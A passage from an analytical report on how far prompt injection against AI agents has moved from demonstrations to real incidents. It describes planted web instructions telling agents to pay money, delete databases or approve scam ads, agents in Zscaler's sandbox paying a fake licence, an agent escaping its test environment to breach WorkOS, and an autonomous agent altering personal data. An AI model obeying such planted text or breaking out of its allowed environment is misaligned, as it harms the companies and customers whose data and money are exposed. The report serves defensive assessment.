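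The syntax error mentioned earlier kept the malicious code from running, and AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS still told users to remove version 1.84.0 because existing installations contained the code. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installs of the extension, but that figure covers every version since launch, so it doesn't show how many people received the malicious one.

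This attacker altered the software, whereas EchoLeak's attacker only sent an email. A filter that checks incoming mail or documents would therefore not have examined the instructions. The attacker also aimed to destroy rather than steal. Because the code failed before it reached the agent, the episode does not show whether the agent would have obeyed.

### Breaches in which the agent was the intruder

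Two breaches from autumn 2026 are easy to confuse with the attacks researchers demonstrated. In September, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, described the first breach reported to it that was blamed on an AI agent acting on its own. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) says the agent logged in to a company's network, searched an application until it found a flaw, then changed personal data and accessed invoices. The AEPD's deputy director cautioned that this account came from the affected organisation and needed further analysis.

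The other victim was WorkOS, an American technology company. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that ARTEX, an AI tool that looks for security holes, escaped a researcher's test environment. It found an old internal application that WorkOS had left reachable from the internet and that accepted an easily guessed development credential. It then downloaded customers' contact details and parts of their sales and support conversations. The researcher came forward, called it an accident and said they had deleted the data. WorkOS and an outside investigator confirmed that the tool was responsible.

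Both intruders got in through conventional weaknesses, and neither hijacked an agent belonging to a victim. The WorkOS breach still helps in judging how likely a company is to notice a leak. The first confirmed access was on 25 October, and an employee spotted unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the download had finished. An attack like EchoLeak, which moves a few lines of text in an image address, would produce no such spike.

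### Planted instructions on live websites

People plant instructions for AI on public web pages. In April 2026 Google published the results of searching Common Crawl, an archive that saves 2 to 3 billion pages a month. Software looked for phrases typical of injected instructions, Gemini classified the intent of each passage, and people checked what was left. Most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection. Many of the actual injections were pranks, and others tried to make assistants recommend a business or avoid the site.

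Google found only a few prompts that aimed to steal data, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that researchers published in 2025, and took this as a sign that attackers were not yet using that research at scale. Google expects this to change. Detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although it doesn't say how many pages that represents.

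The search was more likely to find crude attempts than careful ones. EchoLeak's email never mentioned AI, so a search for stock phrases would not have found it, and Google says it may have missed uncommon wordings. The archive held only public pages, not the company email, support tickets and sales leads where researchers planted most of their text.

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, had taken a more alarming view in March, writing that indirect prompt injection "is no longer merely theoretical but is being actively weaponized". It described a scam page advertising "military glasses", which contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad checker approve it, and twelve other live cases. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. Because it had little way to see which attempts worked, it rated severity by what the text instructed an agent to do, so a hidden comment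 telling an agent to delete its database was rated "critical" even if no agent ever read it.

Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* lists ten examples found by the security company Forcepoint. He writes that in every case an agent reads the page and a real action follows, but names no agent that acted and no victim. One example asks for a secret API key but also tells the assistant not to reveal a "flag", the usual word for the hidden answer in hacking competitions, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Another asks agents to send $5,000 through PayPal. It is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' totals would count it twice.

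In July, the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The one with the clearer criminal purpose uses fake documentation for a programming library to tell AI agents and human developers that they must buy a $3 licence. Zscaler built an agent that could make payments with no spending limit and ran it with 26 models, four of which paid. Zscaler calls this "measurable real-world impact", but the agent ran in a sandbox with no real money at risk.

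The second campaign used a fake version of the cryptocurrency site DeBank, with text telling models it was genuine. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site for comparison, two models accepted it, each in a different test. A company could presumably get much of the same protection by giving its agent a list of trusted sites.

The real-world case closest to one of the flaws in enterprise products involves links that fill in a prompt. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button passes the hidden text to an assistant through the web address, as in SearchLeak, and the text tries to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies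 wanted better recommendations, and Microsoft describes no data theft, but ordinary businesses as well as researchers had started using the technique.

None of these reports identifies an enterprise agent platform where attackers used planted text to extract a customer's data. One reason, according to Google, is that criminals weigh effort against reward and used to regard these attacks as exotic and unreliable. The Drift theft supports this explanation, because attackers used stolen tokens to access hundreds of companies' records without having to manipulate a model.

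### How a demonstration becomes an incident

However, the OECD's AI incident monitor classifies ShareLeak and PipeLeak as an incident, meaning that harm occurred, rather than a hazard. According to the machine-written explanation in its April 2026 entry, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, the flaws "were exploited in practice" and data got out despite patches. But it was Capsule that exploited them, in its own tests. The remark about patches probably comes from the ambiguous VentureBeat headline that also misled Claw Times. The monitor had classified GeminiJack as a hazard, and by that standard Capsule's attacks are hazards too.

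In July, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) made a similar mistake when it said that the campaigns Zscaler found resulted in financial losses. Zscaler found payments to the scammers' cryptocurrency wallet, but they were larger than the price of the fake licence, and Zscaler suggested that they came from earlier attacks. Someone may have paid for the licence, but Zscaler didn't identify a victim.

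Both entries are marked as AI-generated, but a count of incidents would not show that label. Each entry would count as a case of realised harm, even though nobody has named a victim.
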